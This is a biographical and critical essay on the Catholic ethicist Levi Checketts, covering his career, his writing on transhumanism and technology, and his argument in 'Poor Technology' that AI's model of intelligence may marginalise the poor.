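# Levi Checketts: career and writings on technology, AI and poverty

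## Education and teaching in the United States

Levi Checketts is an American Catholic ethicist who writes about technology, especially what artificial intelligence may do to the poor. He is assistant professor of religion and philosophy at Hong Kong Baptist University and associate director of its Centre for Applied Ethics. U.S. Catholic's *Author* page also lists him as co-editor in chief of *Techné*, a philosophy of technology journal, and leader of an Asian research group on AI for the Dicastery for Culture and Education, the Vatican department that runs the Catholic Church's dialogue with culture, science and universities.

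Readers interested in AI are most likely to know Checketts from *Poor Technology: Artificial Intelligence and the Experience of Poverty* (2024). In it, he worries that people will judge a person's worth by one idea of intelligence, that of the wealthy, and will value poor people less because they often think differently. He calls the book "very much autobiographical". He trained in theology and ethics and taught part-time for years before moving to Hong Kong.

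### Notre Dame and Boston

Checketts entered the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, in September 2006 and earned a bachelor's degree in Arabic and theology in May 2010. He came from a poor family and studied on full financial aid. In *The Story of Levi Checketts*, an interview for AI and Faith, a group that brings religious perspectives to questions about AI, he recalls being shocked by how easily his classmates took spending money for granted.

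He also says there that he grew up in a Latter-day Saint (Mormon) household and converted to Catholicism during college. This background is relevant to his early articles, two of which compare Mormon doctrine with that of other Christians. He was drawn partly by the Catholic Church's variety of saints and theological positions, and by its interest in the person as a member of society. Its concern for the poor was harder to reconcile with his family's views. In his last year at Notre Dame he took a class on the Catholic Worker movement, which the journalist Dorothy Day and the French-born activist Peter Maurin founded in New York in 1933 to feed, house and advocate for the poor. Checketts says it was clear to people like Day that the working poor gained from unions, welfare programmes and regulation, all of which his own family tended to oppose. He wondered why so many poor Americans support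 things that seem to go against their interests, and the book came fourteen years after that class.

Behind the class, and behind most of what Checketts has written since, lie three connected pieces of Catholic thought.

Catholic social teaching is the body of papal and other church documents issued since 1891 on work, property, poverty and the common good. The first, Pope Leo XIII's letter *Rerum novarum*, defended private property against socialists, but it also defended a living wage and workers' right to form associations. Later popes applied the same reasoning to new areas such as development and the environment.

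The preferential option for the poor is the principle that the needs and perspective of the worst off come first in judging a society. Latin American bishops popularized the phrase at a meeting in Puebla, Mexico, in 1979, and Pope John Paul II later made it part of papal teaching. The word "preferential" means that the poor have priority, not that the Church cares only for them.

Liberation theology, a movement that began in Latin America, interprets Christianity through the situation of the poor and oppressed. Its best-known statement is *A Theology of Liberation* (1971), by the Peruvian priest Gustavo Gutiérrez. In 1984 the Vatican's doctrinal office criticised some of the movement's writers for relying on Marxist analysis, while insisting that the Church remained committed to the poor. Checketts makes a different criticism, which he returns to in his later work. He thinks even liberation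 theology talks about the poor and does not speak from their perspective.

He went straight from Notre Dame to Boston College, a Jesuit university, where he studied for a master's degree in moral theology, the branch of Catholic theology concerned with how people should act, from September 2010 to May 2012. Checketts's CV, from about 2020, lists his thesis as *Anonymous and Christian Ethics: Protests in the Twenty-First Century*. Anonymous was a loose, leaderless network of internet users. Its members picketed the Church of Scientology in masks in 2008, and in 2010 they attacked the websites of payment companies that had cut off the publisher WikiLeaks. The thesis is the earliest item on the CV that relates to technology.

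### The doctorate at Berkeley

In September 2012 Checketts began a doctorate at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, California. The Union was at the time a consortium of nine Christian seminaries, some Catholic and some Protestant, and centres for Jewish, Islamic, Buddhist and Orthodox studies. Students could take courses across the member schools and at the University of California, Berkeley.

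His degree is in "Ethics and Social Theory". The Graduate Theological Union's *2011-2013 Catalog* (2011), in force when he enrolled, describes a programme for people who want both to argue about what is right and to analyse how societies work. Each student concentrated in ethics or social theory and added a secondary discipline from theology, the sciences or the social sciences. Ethics students also had to learn some social science, and social theory students some moral theory, because the faculty considered the two subjects distinct but "intrinsically related".

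The requirements followed from that conviction. Students generally took two courses on the history of Western social and ethical thought, and a third on either the methods of ethics or the foundations of social theory. They needed research competence in two languages besides their own. They then took five written examinations. The first covered the major figures in the history of both fields. The second covered the student's concentration, which for ethicists meant methods of moral argument and theories of justice and human rights. The third covered the secondary discipline. Students shaped the last two, a timed paper and an essay of about thirty pages, around their research interests. A final oral examination covered all of this material. Checketts passed with distinction in November 2015.

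The Union also required every PhD student to work with a scholar from outside theology and religious studies, so that dissertations would have to meet the standards of another discipline too. Checketts's committee consisted of his adviser Lisa Fullam, a moral theologian who also holds a veterinary degree; the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters; and Rodolfo John Alaniz of the University of Texas at Austin. His dissertation, *Homo Gubernator: A Moral Anthropology for New Technologies*, aimed to develop a new understanding of what it is to be human for use in Catholic ethics, according to the Graduate Theological Union's *2017-2018 GTU Graduates*. His degree is dated 31 January 2018, a little under five and a half years after he started.

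Checketts told AI and Faith that during his graduate studies he turned to the theological ethics of technology, which few people had then developed. He said he had to "bracket" poverty because he could not work out how to address it.

Checketts drew on science and technology studies (STS), a field that examines how social forces shape science and technology, and how science and technology shape society in turn. Its researchers study laboratories, firms and users, and ask why one design or theory was adopted over others, without assuming that this was simply because it was the best. The approach is useful to ethicists because, if people's choices and interests shape a machine, ethicists can question those choices before the machine is finished as well as afterwards. Checketts became an affiliate of a research centre for science, technology and medicine studies in September 2014 and joined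 the field's main scholarly society.

### Teaching

Checketts had begun teaching a month earlier. Over the next six years he worked for seven institutions around San Francisco Bay and in Monterey, mostly as an adjunct, a teacher hired by the course or term with no promise of a permanent job.

| Institution | Position | Dates | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate Theological Union, Berkeley | Newhall Fellow | August–December 2014; January–May 2017 | Industrial ethics; theology and technology |
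| Holy Names University, Oakland | Adjunct professor, philosophy and religious studies | From August 2014 | Ethics at work, moral choices, world religions, the human person, general survey courses |
| Institute for Leadership in Ministry, San Jose | Instructor | January 2017–September 2019 | Moral theology |
| Jesuit School of Theology of Santa Clara University, Berkeley | Adjunct lecturer | January–May 2018 | Technology and theology |
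| Saint Mary's College of California, Moraga | Adjunct assistant professor | From October 2018 | Business ethics; ethics |
| School of Ministry, Diocese of Monterey | Instructor | November–December 2019 | Moral theology |
| Santa Clara University, pastoral ministries programme | Quarterly adjunct lecturer | About 2020 | Catholic social teaching |

The Newhall Fellowships are competitive awards for doctoral students who teach or do research with a faculty mentor. Under the Graduate Theological Union's *Newhall Fellowship* rules for a recent round, an award is generally at least $3,000 a semester for five to ten hours of work a week. Checketts won two. The Graduate Theological Union's *Current and Past Recipients of the Newhall Award* lists the first, with Randall Miller as mentor, under the course title "Industrial Ethics: The Rise of Capitalism, the Crisis of Labor, and the Working Class".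 Midway through a doctorate on technology, he was teaching seminarians and other graduate students about wage labour, focusing on the period when machines first transformed it. So he set poverty aside more in his research than in his teaching. The second fellowship, with Fullam, supported a course on theology and technology, and a course with nearly the same title followed at the Jesuit School of Theology a year later.

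Checketts taught longest at Holy Names, a small Catholic university in Oakland, where he gave at least seven courses, from an introduction to ethics in the workplace to surveys of the premodern, modern and contemporary worlds. At Saint Mary's, another Catholic college, he taught mainly business ethics. He later said the contrast between poorer and richer business-ethics students at two schools helped him see how poverty was relevant to AI.

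The diocesan courses had a different audience, since Catholic dioceses run such programmes to prepare lay people and deacons for parish work. Moral theology is a standard part of them. In the autumn of 2019, Checketts taught at Saint Mary's and Holy Names, finished in San Jose and began the short course for Monterey, all within four months.

The end dates of the two longest posts, at Holy Names and Saint Mary's, are less certain than their start dates. The CV marks both as current in about 2020, but the last dated courses it lists at either are from autumn 2019. Hong Kong Baptist University's profile of Checketts lists both among the places where he taught before coming to Hong Kong, so he had left them by then. The post in Santa Clara's pastoral ministries programme seems to be the latest of the American ones, since it is missing from the CV and Santa Clara University's *Levi Checketts*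 mentions it together with his place on a joint committee on AI with the Vatican, which he joined in March 2020.

Sophia Park, a religious sister and professor of religious studies, was also a colleague of Checketts at Holy Names. While helping him apply for teaching positions, she told him that he needed to make his own voice clearer. Checketts had learned to write like an academic, and he realised that he didn't talk that way to his students and that people where he came from didn't either. Park's advice led him to suspect that education itself separates a person from the way the poor often think.

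### Union and church work

As an adjunct at Holy Names, Checketts sat on the collective bargaining team from May to December 2017. In January 2018 he joined the university's joint labour-management committee, where his CV still listed him in about 2020. *Rerum novarum* had defended workers' right to organise, and unions were one of the issues that had divided the Catholic Worker movement from his family. During the same years he held a student seat on the Graduate Theological Union's Doctoral Council, which gives final approval to dissertation proposals.

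The CV also lists two posts in Korean congregations of the United Methodist Church, a Protestant denomination, although Checketts was by then a Catholic. He was English ministry pastor at Oakland Korean United Methodist Church from March 2013 to September 2017, which covers nearly all of his doctorate. A year later he became English ministry associate pastor at Jesus Love Korean United Methodist Church in Cupertino, and still held that post in about 2020. In Korean American churches, the English ministry usually serves younger members, often the children of immigrants, who are more comfortable in English than in Korean.

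In his last years in California, Checketts combined his church work and academic work in Cupertino, the Silicon Valley city where Apple is based. With a Methodist grant for 2020, he planned "Being Light for the World in Silicon Valley", a religious education programme on science and technology for young Asian and Asian American Christians working in the technology industry.

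## First research: transhumanism, religion and machines

Before poverty became his main subject, Checketts wrote mostly about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and death. Most of its founders were secular, but they promise some of the same things as religions, including eternal life. Ted Peters, who was on Checketts's dissertation committee, helped start the project Theologians Testing Transhumanism, and Checketts spoke at one of its meetings in December 2016. His CV lists the talk as "Can a Mormon Be a Transhumanist? A Response from an Apostate". Some Mormons would answer yes, including Lincoln Cannon, whom Peters (2024) quotes in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*. Cannon considers Mormonism implicitly transhumanist already, partly because it teaches that God has a body and that people can become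 divine.

### Homo gubernator

Checketts built his dissertation around the steersman, the *gubernator* of its Latin title. He called it a "moral anthropology", an account of human nature that can guide how people act. Other Latin names for humanity emphasize knowing (*homo sapiens*) or making (*homo faber*), while this one emphasizes choosing a direction. A steersman does not control the sea or the wind, but he is responsible for where the ship goes. Applied to new technology, the image suggests that people should neither go along with every invention nor refuse all change. It also has a history in computing, since the mathematician Norbert Wiener took "cybernetics", his name for the study of control in animals and machines, from the Greek word for steersman.

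In these years Checketts argued most often against patternism, the theory that a person's identity is a pattern in the brain. If the theory is right, a computer running the same pattern would be the same person, who could then outlive the body. In a public talk in Berkeley in November 2019, Checketts discussed this hope using the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner's idea of a "techno-mirror", in which people's machines reflect what they think people are. Early AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky wanted to build a machine that thought as humans do, and some of their successors want to copy their own minds into computers. The talk's abstract includes a warning that uploading would define the human being by "brute force". Engineers would, in effect, settle an old philosophical and religious question by building one answer to it, without showing that the answer was right.

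Checketts's alternative draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that evolution was moving towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. In the talk, Checketts uses Hefner's phrase "created co-creators" to describe humans as evolved creatures who create in imitation of God but are called to cooperate with God.

He brought Teilhard and the steersman together in "Homo Gubernator as a Teilhardian-Catholic Response to Transhumanism", a chapter in *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* (Gouw, Green and Peters, 2022). The book came from the Berkeley project and collects essays by believers who welcome transhumanism and by others who do not. Like transhumanists, Teilhard thought that humanity was unfinished and that science and technology were part of its development. He differs from them on where that development should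 lead and whether humans decide this alone.

Peters's main objection to transhumanism is that greater intelligence does not cure sin, and that uploaded minds would only prolong it. This is also a problem for Teilhard, whose theology places so much hope in scientific progress. Checketts seems to have looked for an answer, since in June 2019 he gave a paper to the Catholic Theological Society of America on reading Teilhard "against Himself on Violence". The larger question is still open among Catholics. In 2026 a writer in the National Catholic Reporter, an American newspaper, contrasted Teilhard's evolving humanity with the fixed human essence assumed in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*.

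Around 2020, Checketts planned to turn his dissertation into two books, one on STS and the philosophical ethics of technology and the other on the foundations of a Catholic ethics of technology.

### Why the older accounts were not enough

His reasons for wanting a new account of the human being are clearest in *New Technologies—Old Anthropologies?* (2017), published in the journal *Religions* while he was finishing his doctorate. The publisher also included it in a collection, *Religion and the New Technologies* (2017). Checketts starts from the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who wrote eighty years earlier that Christians could no longer rely on the accounts of humanity inherited from the early Church, medieval theology and humanism, because machines had raised new questions. Checketts thinks nobody has properly answered Berdyaev, and he uses mind uploading to show why.

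Supporters of uploading, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, need powerful enough computers, software that can do what a brain does, and a better understanding of the brain. The third is the hardest. Some hope to avoid the problem by scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it without knowing how it works. As patternists, they think the copy would be the original person, just as a poem is the same poem on bark, vellum or paper. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, by contrast, calls uploading "a novel way to commit suicide".

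Checketts compares three thinkers whose views also rule uploading out:

- Brent Waters, a Protestant theologian, follows Augustine. Christians are pilgrims on their way to a heavenly city, and because they trust in Christ's resurrection they need not fear death as transhumanists do.
- Celia Deane-Drummond, a Catholic theologian, combines Thomas Aquinas with evolutionary biology. Humans are animals whom God's grace transforms, so it is wrong to try to leave the animal behind or to control the future so fully that grace has no place in it.
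- Francis Fukuyama, a secular thinker, bases human dignity on "Factor X", a combination of human qualities that he refuses to reduce to reason, language, feeling or any other single one. He wants to protect humanity's genetic inheritance, which uploading would make obsolete.

These critics would all reject uploading, but their reasons conflict. Checketts says that if Deane-Drummond is right about what a human being is, then Fukuyama and Waters are wrong. Transhumanists can therefore dismiss the whole argument as a difference of opinion. They can also borrow from their critics, taking the separation of soul and body from Augustine, the idea of transformation from Aquinas and a secular outlook from Fukuyama.

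Checketts therefore turns to STS to ask where patternism came from. He relies on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that modern people wrongly imagine a clean division between nature, which scientists discover, and society, which humans make, when in practice the two are always mixed. Checketts then uses the work of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to trace patternism back through Alan Turing's theory of computing to an ancient Greek idea that thinking is calculation. According to this history, patternism is a very old philosophical position that its supporters mistake for a scientific finding.

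He sees several dangers in that mistake. A successful scientific theory usually replaces its rivals, whereas philosophical theories coexist, and patternism has not earned the authority of a scientific theory. Scientific models also change, and anyone who had given up their body because of a mistaken model would be dead. Finally, no laboratory test could show that the person had survived. If a program answered every question exactly as Kurzweil would, supporters would accept it as Kurzweil, but opponents could still call it a clever imitation.

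This last point is the strongest part of the article, and it does not depend on Latour. The use of Latour is weaker. If science and philosophy are always mixed, it is hard to accuse the patternists of confusing them. Checketts would probably reply that he objects only to their claim to be doing pure science. Patternism's Greek origins do not refute it either, since an old idea can still be true. Checketts also gives an incorrect supporting detail when he says that the body replaces all its cells every seven years. Most neurons in the cerebral cortex last a lifetime, which matters here because patternism is a theory about brains.

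He applies the same lesson to theologians. Augustine relied on Neoplatonic philosophy and Aquinas on Aristotle's science, so Checketts argues that Christians should not hold too strictly to either theologian's account of the person. In his view, human nature is not "finished", and Christians may have to understand themselves in new terms if a mind upload ever seems to succeed. The dissertation can be read as his attempt at the new anthropology that Berdyaev had asked for.

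### How technology has shaped Christianity

Another 2017 article, *The cross and the computer*, uses Latour to examine the broader relationship between Christianity and technology. Many Christian writers on technology had borrowed a scheme from *Christ and Culture* (1951), in which the American theologian H. Richard Niebuhr described five positions that Christians take towards the surrounding culture. They may oppose it, agree with it, place Christ above it, live in tension with it or try to transform it. In the article's abstract, Checketts argues that biases built into this scheme lead writers to overlook how Christianity and technology really affect each other.

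He prefers actor-network theory, the approach that Latour helped develop within STS. Its researchers trace particular connections among people, objects and institutions, rather than starting with "religion" and "technology" and asking how they relate. They count anything that makes a difference to the outcome as an "actor", whether or not it is human. In *Exploring the social without a separate domain for religion*, the scholars of religion Lassander and Ingman describe Latour's complaint that sociologists expect powerful umbrella concepts to explain too much. Niebuhr's "culture" is such a concept. A Christian might welcome printed Bibles, distrust television and never think about the clock that sets the time of Mass, and no single attitude to culture covers all of these. Checketts concludes that Christianity sometimes shapes new technologies and is sometimes shaped by them.

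He gave examples in a paper for the Society for Philosophy and Technology's conference in Darmstadt in June 2017, where he also won the society's award for an outstanding graduate paper. The published version, *The Sacrality of Things* (Checketts, 2021), appeared in *Techné*, which he now helps edit. In the abstract, he challenges the philosophers Carl Mitcham and Albert Borgmann, who hold that the character of technology is at odds with that of Christian life. He answers from the history of theology. Christian teaching about who Jesus was depends on crucifixion, a Roman technique of execution. The study of the Bible owes much to the printing press, and the theology of mission to the ships that carried missionaries across oceans.

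He then distinguishes two ways technology can enter religion. A technology is sacred when believers make it an object of devotion, as they do with relics, icons or the cross on an altar. It is sacramental when it widens or narrows what theologians can think about, as the printing press did.

The examples make it hard to argue that Christianity could have existed without technology, but they are less effective against someone who objects to modern technology in particular, or to its effects on daily life. Christianity can also depend on a technology without being compatible with it. Christians venerate the cross because of what they believe God did with it, but few would say that crucifixion itself was in harmony with their faith.

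### Work after automation

In 2018 Checketts wrote about the effect of machines on workers in *Idle Hands and the Omega Point*, a chapter in Peters's edited volume *AI and IA: Utopia or Extinction?* The chapter's abstract distinguishes three Catholic views of labour: as drudgery, as a dignified calling and as an obstacle. Checketts explained these views more fully in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and Christian Work in a Post-Labor Society*, an essay he wrote for AI and Faith shortly before moving to Hong Kong.

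| View of work | Source | What it implies about automation |
|---|---|---|
| A punishment for Adam's sin that also keeps people from laziness | Augustine's doctrine of original sin; the economist and Anglican priest Thomas Malthus | It encourages vice |
| A dignified activity through which people support their families, serve others and glorify God | Catholic social teaching | It takes away chances to do these things |
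| A remnant of an earlier stage that humanity should overcome | Teilhard | It frees people for thought and creation |

Checketts accepts that earlier machines created new jobs as they destroyed old ones. He thinks AI may be different, because robots under an AI supervisor could do nearly all the work of a factory. If such automation spread to farming, construction and transport, people would no longer need to work to survive.

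Checketts himself agrees with Teilhard that an end to drudgery would be welcome, and with Catholic social teaching that work has value as service to others. These views are compatible if work means more than earning a living. Jesus compares his followers to labourers in a vineyard and a harvest, and Christians have long counted feeding the hungry, visiting prisoners and burying the dead as works of mercy. This work would remain after drudgery ended, as would teaching, art and prayer. Checketts says Christians will have work to do until God's kingdom is complete.

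The argument is most convincing for someone whose income is safe. Machines that produce enough food for everyone do not feed a dismissed warehouse worker who has no money to buy it. The essay acknowledges that new technology puts people out of work, but then says that material conditions would no longer limit what people can do, which assumes that the proceeds have already been shared. The 2018 abstract is more direct, naming the distribution of resources as one of two "ultimate issues" in a world without labour, along with idleness. If most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages, then those who live on wages alone are the first to lose from automation, while the owners of the machines gain. Checketts had therefore connected AI with economic justice by 2018, though he was asking what the poor might lose and not yet how they think.

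### Reviving *Theology and Technology*

Checketts also wanted other scholars to have a common starting point. In 1984 Mitcham and Jim Grote edited *Theology and Technology*, a large collection of Christian essays with a bibliography. After moving to Hong Kong, Checketts brought it back into print with Wipf and Stock. He worked with Mitcham alone, since Grote had died in 2013. The new edition keeps all the original essays unchanged but divides them into two volumes. The first contains the general approaches, organised around Niebuhr's scheme, and the second covers the Bible, earlier theology and questions of interpretation. Checketts added a foreword to both volumes, and an essay and a conclusion to the first. Mitcham also wrote a new essay for the first volume, questioning his own earlier approach.

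In Checketts's view, theologians had tried and failed several times to start such a field, and each new group lacked shared texts to argue about. AI and Faith gives another reason in its notice of the new edition: readers may assume that theology from before 2015 has nothing to offer on AI, or that they can only adapt much older figures such as Aquinas and Luther. The essays disagree with one another. George Blair argues that God is unchanging and so has no stake in what happens to the world, while Wilhelm Fudpucker thinks that technology and Christianity have the same purpose.

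One academic reviewer was sceptical at first, arguing that fields requiring everyone to begin from the same "foundation" also tend to control who is taken seriously. The 1984 contributors, the reviewer wrote, were all men, nearly all white, and trained in Europe or North America. The reviewer came to value the collection for its disagreements and praised Checketts's criticism of Niebuhr, but thought the second volume also needed a new essay, preferably by someone from outside that group. Checketts had admitted the problem himself, and in the new edition he asks how different theology and technology might look to a person without a dominant place in Christianity.

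## The argument about AI and the poor

Checketts grew up poor, though he had set poverty aside in his graduate research. He told AI and Faith that his family never starved but had no money for doctors' visits, new clothes or fresh food. They owned their houses for most of his childhood, so they may not have looked poor to outsiders.

Checketts returned to the subject while teaching business ethics, when he noticed the contrast between poorer and richer students. These classes were probably at Holy Names and Saint Mary's, the only colleges where his CV lists such courses. He also noticed how some business models depend on technology. Sophia Park's advice to write in his own voice then gave him a reason to use what he knew.

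The book began with a talk called "Idolatry and AI". Union Theological Seminary's *Artificial Intelligence*, the programme for a one-day conference in New York on 30 January 2020, lists Checketts on a panel about ethics and religion with Ted Peters. He later told Living Lutheran, an American church magazine, that the talk was about Jesus's two great commandments, to love God and to love one's neighbour. Some Silicon Valley engineers were calling AI a new god, and one had founded a church, Way of the Future, to worship it. Checketts called this idolatry, and he thought it harmed the neighbour too. Christians believe that God made humans in his image, so if people put AI in God's place, AI becomes their picture of a worthy human being, and anyone who thinks differently from an algorithm falls short.

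When he recalls the talk, he names neurodivergent people, whose minds work differently from the norm, as most at risk. Two years later he made the same argument about the poor.

### The 2022 article

Checketts (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Marginalization of the Poor*, wrote for Catholic ethicists, in the *Journal of Moral Theology*. His argument has five steps:

1. AI researchers treat intelligence as calculation.
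2. This idea of intelligence reflects one social class, their own.
3. Poverty gives people other tastes, priorities and ways of judging.
4. As AI spreads, society will take it as the measure of intelligence, and the poor will look unintelligent.
5. Most moral theories connect a person's worth with intelligence, so the poor will also seem to be worth less.

Checketts traces the idea that thinking is calculation back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. In 1950, Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a questioner exchanging written messages could tell a machine from a person. Wiener described both animals and machines as systems that take in information and correct their own behaviour. Neither approach gives special importance to a thinker's body, upbringing or income.

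Checketts argues that programmers tend to see intelligence as whatever they have themselves, so their idea of it reflects wealthy, able-bodied white men. Where that idea came from doesn't settle whether it is right, so his argument depends much more on whether poor people actually think differently.

Here Checketts relies on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued in *Distinction* that taste marks social class. People define their taste largely by disgust at other people's, and the upper classes define theirs against working-class taste. Checketts's example is the rock band Nickelback, which has had many hits with working-class themes but is one of the most hated groups in music. The poor do not simply choose their tastes, because income, free time and the shops within reach push them towards instant food and cheap goods that wear out.

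He adds scarcity and shame to this account. A poor person may not know where the next meal is coming from or, in milder cases, may have nothing to fall back on if something goes wrong. Such a person makes choices to survive, while the ideal decision-maker in AI research picks the option with the best predicted outcome. Checketts writes that an AI will never fall for a payday loan or a pyramid scheme, feel ashamed of its class, or know the solidarity that poor people can feel with one another.

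An economist could accept nearly all of these observations and still reject the conclusion. Instant food is a sensible purchase for someone with two jobs and no time to cook. A payday loan may be the least bad choice when the rent is due tomorrow. If so, the poor calculate like everyone else, but with less money and time, and the standard model of rational choice describes them well.

In his best answer, Checketts cites psychologists at Berkeley who found that people of lower social status were more generous, trusting and helpful. He attributes this to empathy with others in need, not calculated self-interest. Later studies with larger samples have often failed to replicate the finding, and some have found the reverse. The article therefore shows convincingly that poverty changes what people choose, but its evidence that poverty gives them a different kind of reasoning is much weaker.

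This description of AI is also dated. A program that always computes the best outcome is more like the planning and game-playing systems of earlier AI research than a chatbot, which learns from enormous amounts of human writing, including people's bad decisions. Checketts acknowledges in a footnote that an AI could learn poor people's choices from data, though without their anxiety. He later gave Living Lutheran a version of the argument that fits chatbots better. He said that schools teach the upper classes' diction, manners and ideas of a logical argument as signs of intelligence, and that developers train AI on language of that kind. An AI can then favour the rich through the way it talks, even if it doesn't calculate the best outcome.

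### How a word could lower someone's standing

Checketts rejects the objection that "intelligence" means one thing for computers and another for people, because researchers keep judging programs against people in conversation, in working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to and in reading scans for breast cancer.

Checketts uses actor-network theory, which he had earlier applied to religion, to explain how the computer's version of intelligence could win. On this theory, an invention succeeds when its backers "enrol" enough others, from funders and officials to materials and machines. A French electric car project failed in the 1970s because too few of the necessary parties cooperated. AI has the support of the richest companies in the world, the American military and celebrities such as Elon Musk. If all of them call AI intelligent, Checketts expects everyone else to accept their meaning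 of the word and look down on people who don't fit it.

This is a prediction about public opinion, and the article has no survey evidence for it. People could just as well react the other way. When computers beat the best chess players, many people decided that chess had never needed real intelligence. If machines take over calculation, people may come to value what they think machines lack, such as kindness or practical sense, and the poor would lose nothing as a result.

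The last step of the argument is about dignity, the worth that every person has. Aquinas says humans are made in God's image in that they are intelligent and free, and Checketts finds reason or intelligence at the centre of nearly every moral theory since. He overstates this when he includes utilitarianism, since its founder, Jeremy Bentham, said that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. But he does find a real problem for Catholics, who have to explain how they can base dignity on reason and also give priority to people whose reason society despises.

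He thinks Christians can solve this problem in two ways. They can deny that intelligence gives people their dignity, which would also help explain why animals and people with severe cognitive disabilities matter. Or they can keep the connection and insist on a broader idea of intelligence that includes the drive to survive and an awareness of one's place in society. Checketts mostly takes the second approach. He wants to turn the preferential option *for* the poor into an option *of* the poor, in which poor people's own view of the world takes priority over that of the comfortable.

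### What the book adds

Checketts turned the article into a 281-page book, *Poor Technology* (2024). The fullest summary of the book is mathematician Mayla Boguslav's review for AI and Faith, *How do we help a broken world?*

The opening chapter traces the idea that thinking is calculation through a longer history. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, Claude Shannon and Turing contributed to the belief that a machine can hold information, that any information can become a string of ones and zeros, and that one digital computer can imitate any other. If one also assumes that humans are machines, a computer with a human mind seems possible. Researchers had no agreed way to measure consciousness, so they settled on intelligence, for which IQ tests already gave a number.

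The second chapter is about bias, and its best example predates AI. "Computer" was once a job title, held mostly by women, and computing gained its reputation as work for the intelligent only after men took it over. This example supports Checketts's main claim better than much of the 2022 article does, because the work kept its name while its prestige changed with the people doing it.

In the third chapter he turns to Marx. A company profits by selling things for more than they cost to produce, and wages are part of that cost, so its owners have a standing reason to replace workers with machines. He had already asked in a 2018 article who would share in the gains from automation. Now he adds that the rich use the poor as an example of what not to be. For instance, politicians make welfare claimants take drug tests, even though the tests cost more than they save.

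The fourth chapter, on what poverty is like, is the centre of the book. Checketts defines poverty as "scarcity or insecurity of necessary resources", which covers a family like his own that has enough today but could lose it next month. He describes four features of poor people's lives: lack of resources, tastes formed by their circumstances, a survival mentality and an awareness of class. He also admits that the worst off are the least able to put their lives into words, so any account of poverty, including his, comes from someone better placed. He partly addresses this by drawing on films and television, such as *Parasite*, in which a poor Korean family cheats its way into jobs with a rich one, pushing out other servants in the process.

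In the fifth chapter, Checketts considers what could replace the present arrangement. He recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s and whom the government suppressed. He then discusses the contrast that the Jesuit theologians Ignacio Ellacuría and Jon Sobrino drew between a "civilization of wealth" and a "civilization of poverty". A civilization of poverty would meet everyone's basic needs before anyone pursued profit.

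Checketts imagines a "poor AI", in which poor people would take part at every stage, from deciding what to fund, through research and training, to putting the system to use. In 2022 he thought that an AI trained by and for the poor might carry the authority that the rich now have, and that the main obstacle was funding. By 2024 he was more doubtful. He told AI and Faith that the idea still treats poverty as a mathematical problem, when society already has the resources to deal with it but lacks the will.

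### "Who benefits?"

In Living Lutheran, Checketts proposes judging a technology by who benefits from it. He says people should pause if the poor do not clearly benefit, resist if others benefit at the expense of the poor, and make drastic changes if the technology harms the poor.

Suppose a state wants software that looks for fraud in welfare claims, to save staff time and prevent some improper payments. Honest claimants gain only if the savings go back into benefits, which nobody has promised, so officials should pause before buying the software. If it can stop a payment before anyone has looked at the case, the state saves money partly by withholding it from people who did nothing wrong, and under Checketts's test the software should be resisted. If families miss the rent and cannot reach anyone with the power to correct the mistake, the state should give the decision back to caseworkers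 and repay what it owes.

Something similar happened in Australia under a scheme known as Robodebt. The government averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported for each one. People with irregular work appeared to have lied, and the government demanded money that many did not owe. The method was simple arithmetic and used no AI, but officials trusted it, and the people it harmed had to prove it wrong. Checketts's worry about automated welfare therefore doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is.

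Checketts told AI and Faith that Americans treat welfare fraud as far worse than wage theft, in which employers fail to pay workers what they have earned. Software like that used to look for welfare fraud could also search payroll records for missing overtime pay. This would mainly benefit low-paid workers, and its mistakes would first affect employers, who can usually afford a lawyer. A government that buys only the welfare fraud software has made a political choice about whom to suspect.

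The test is a rough rule for making decisions. Hardly any policy benefits the poor "unequivocally" (Checketts's word). Even a crackdown on wage theft might lead some employers to cut hours. Pausing can also hurt people if the existing system is slow or unfair. The test works better as a way to assign the burden of justification, which it puts on whoever wants to install the machine.

### Objections

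America, a Jesuit magazine, has quoted *Poor Technology* in support of the view that AI speeds up inequalities it did not create. An academic reviewer admired the book but was less sure about its remedy. The reviewer argued that some poor people would probably defend middle-class values if asked, and that Checketts may end up, like Pope Leo XIII in 1891, asking the owners of capital to treat workers better. The reviewer also thought that Black theology and the theologies of Black and Latina women would have made Checketts less pessimistic about finding theology from the perspective of the poor.

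Checketts had anticipated the point about values, because his own family had left him with the same question. In the 2022 article he says the upper classes impose their values on the poor. Ronald Reagan's stories about a "welfare queen" persuaded many poor Americans that only lazy people take government aid. Hard-working poor people often see their poverty as temporary and look down on neighbours who claim benefits. He also notes that poor white Americans were almost evenly divided over the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, while poor Black Americans supported it more strongly.

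This explains the disagreement, but if Checketts treats a poor person's conservative opinions as borrowed from the rich, someone has to decide which opinions are really the poor's own. So far a professor has made that decision, although the option *of* the poor was supposed to end that arrangement. His "poor AI" has the same difficulty, because its builders would have to either include the views of poor people who despise welfare or filter them out and stop listening to some of the poor.

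His answer to the comparison with Leo XIII is weaker. In the article, he asks Christians to press governments for regulation, which goes beyond an appeal to conscience. He also suggests that the Church, with more than a billion members, could refuse to cooperate with harmful AI. But the book's conclusion depends on the rich learning to listen to poor people's stories, and Boguslav, a sympathetic reader, ends her review by urging everyone to stop fighting and hear one another out. Leo went further by defending workers' associations. Checketts has sat on a union bargaining team, and he mentions in the article that union members tend to be more conscious of class, yet unions have little place in his remedy.

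### Dignity and capability

Checketts's claims about what AI can do have dated more than his claims about what people are worth. In 2022 he wrote that no AI had clearly passed the Turing test, which is now out of date. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time and then say which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people judged it to be the human 73% of the time.

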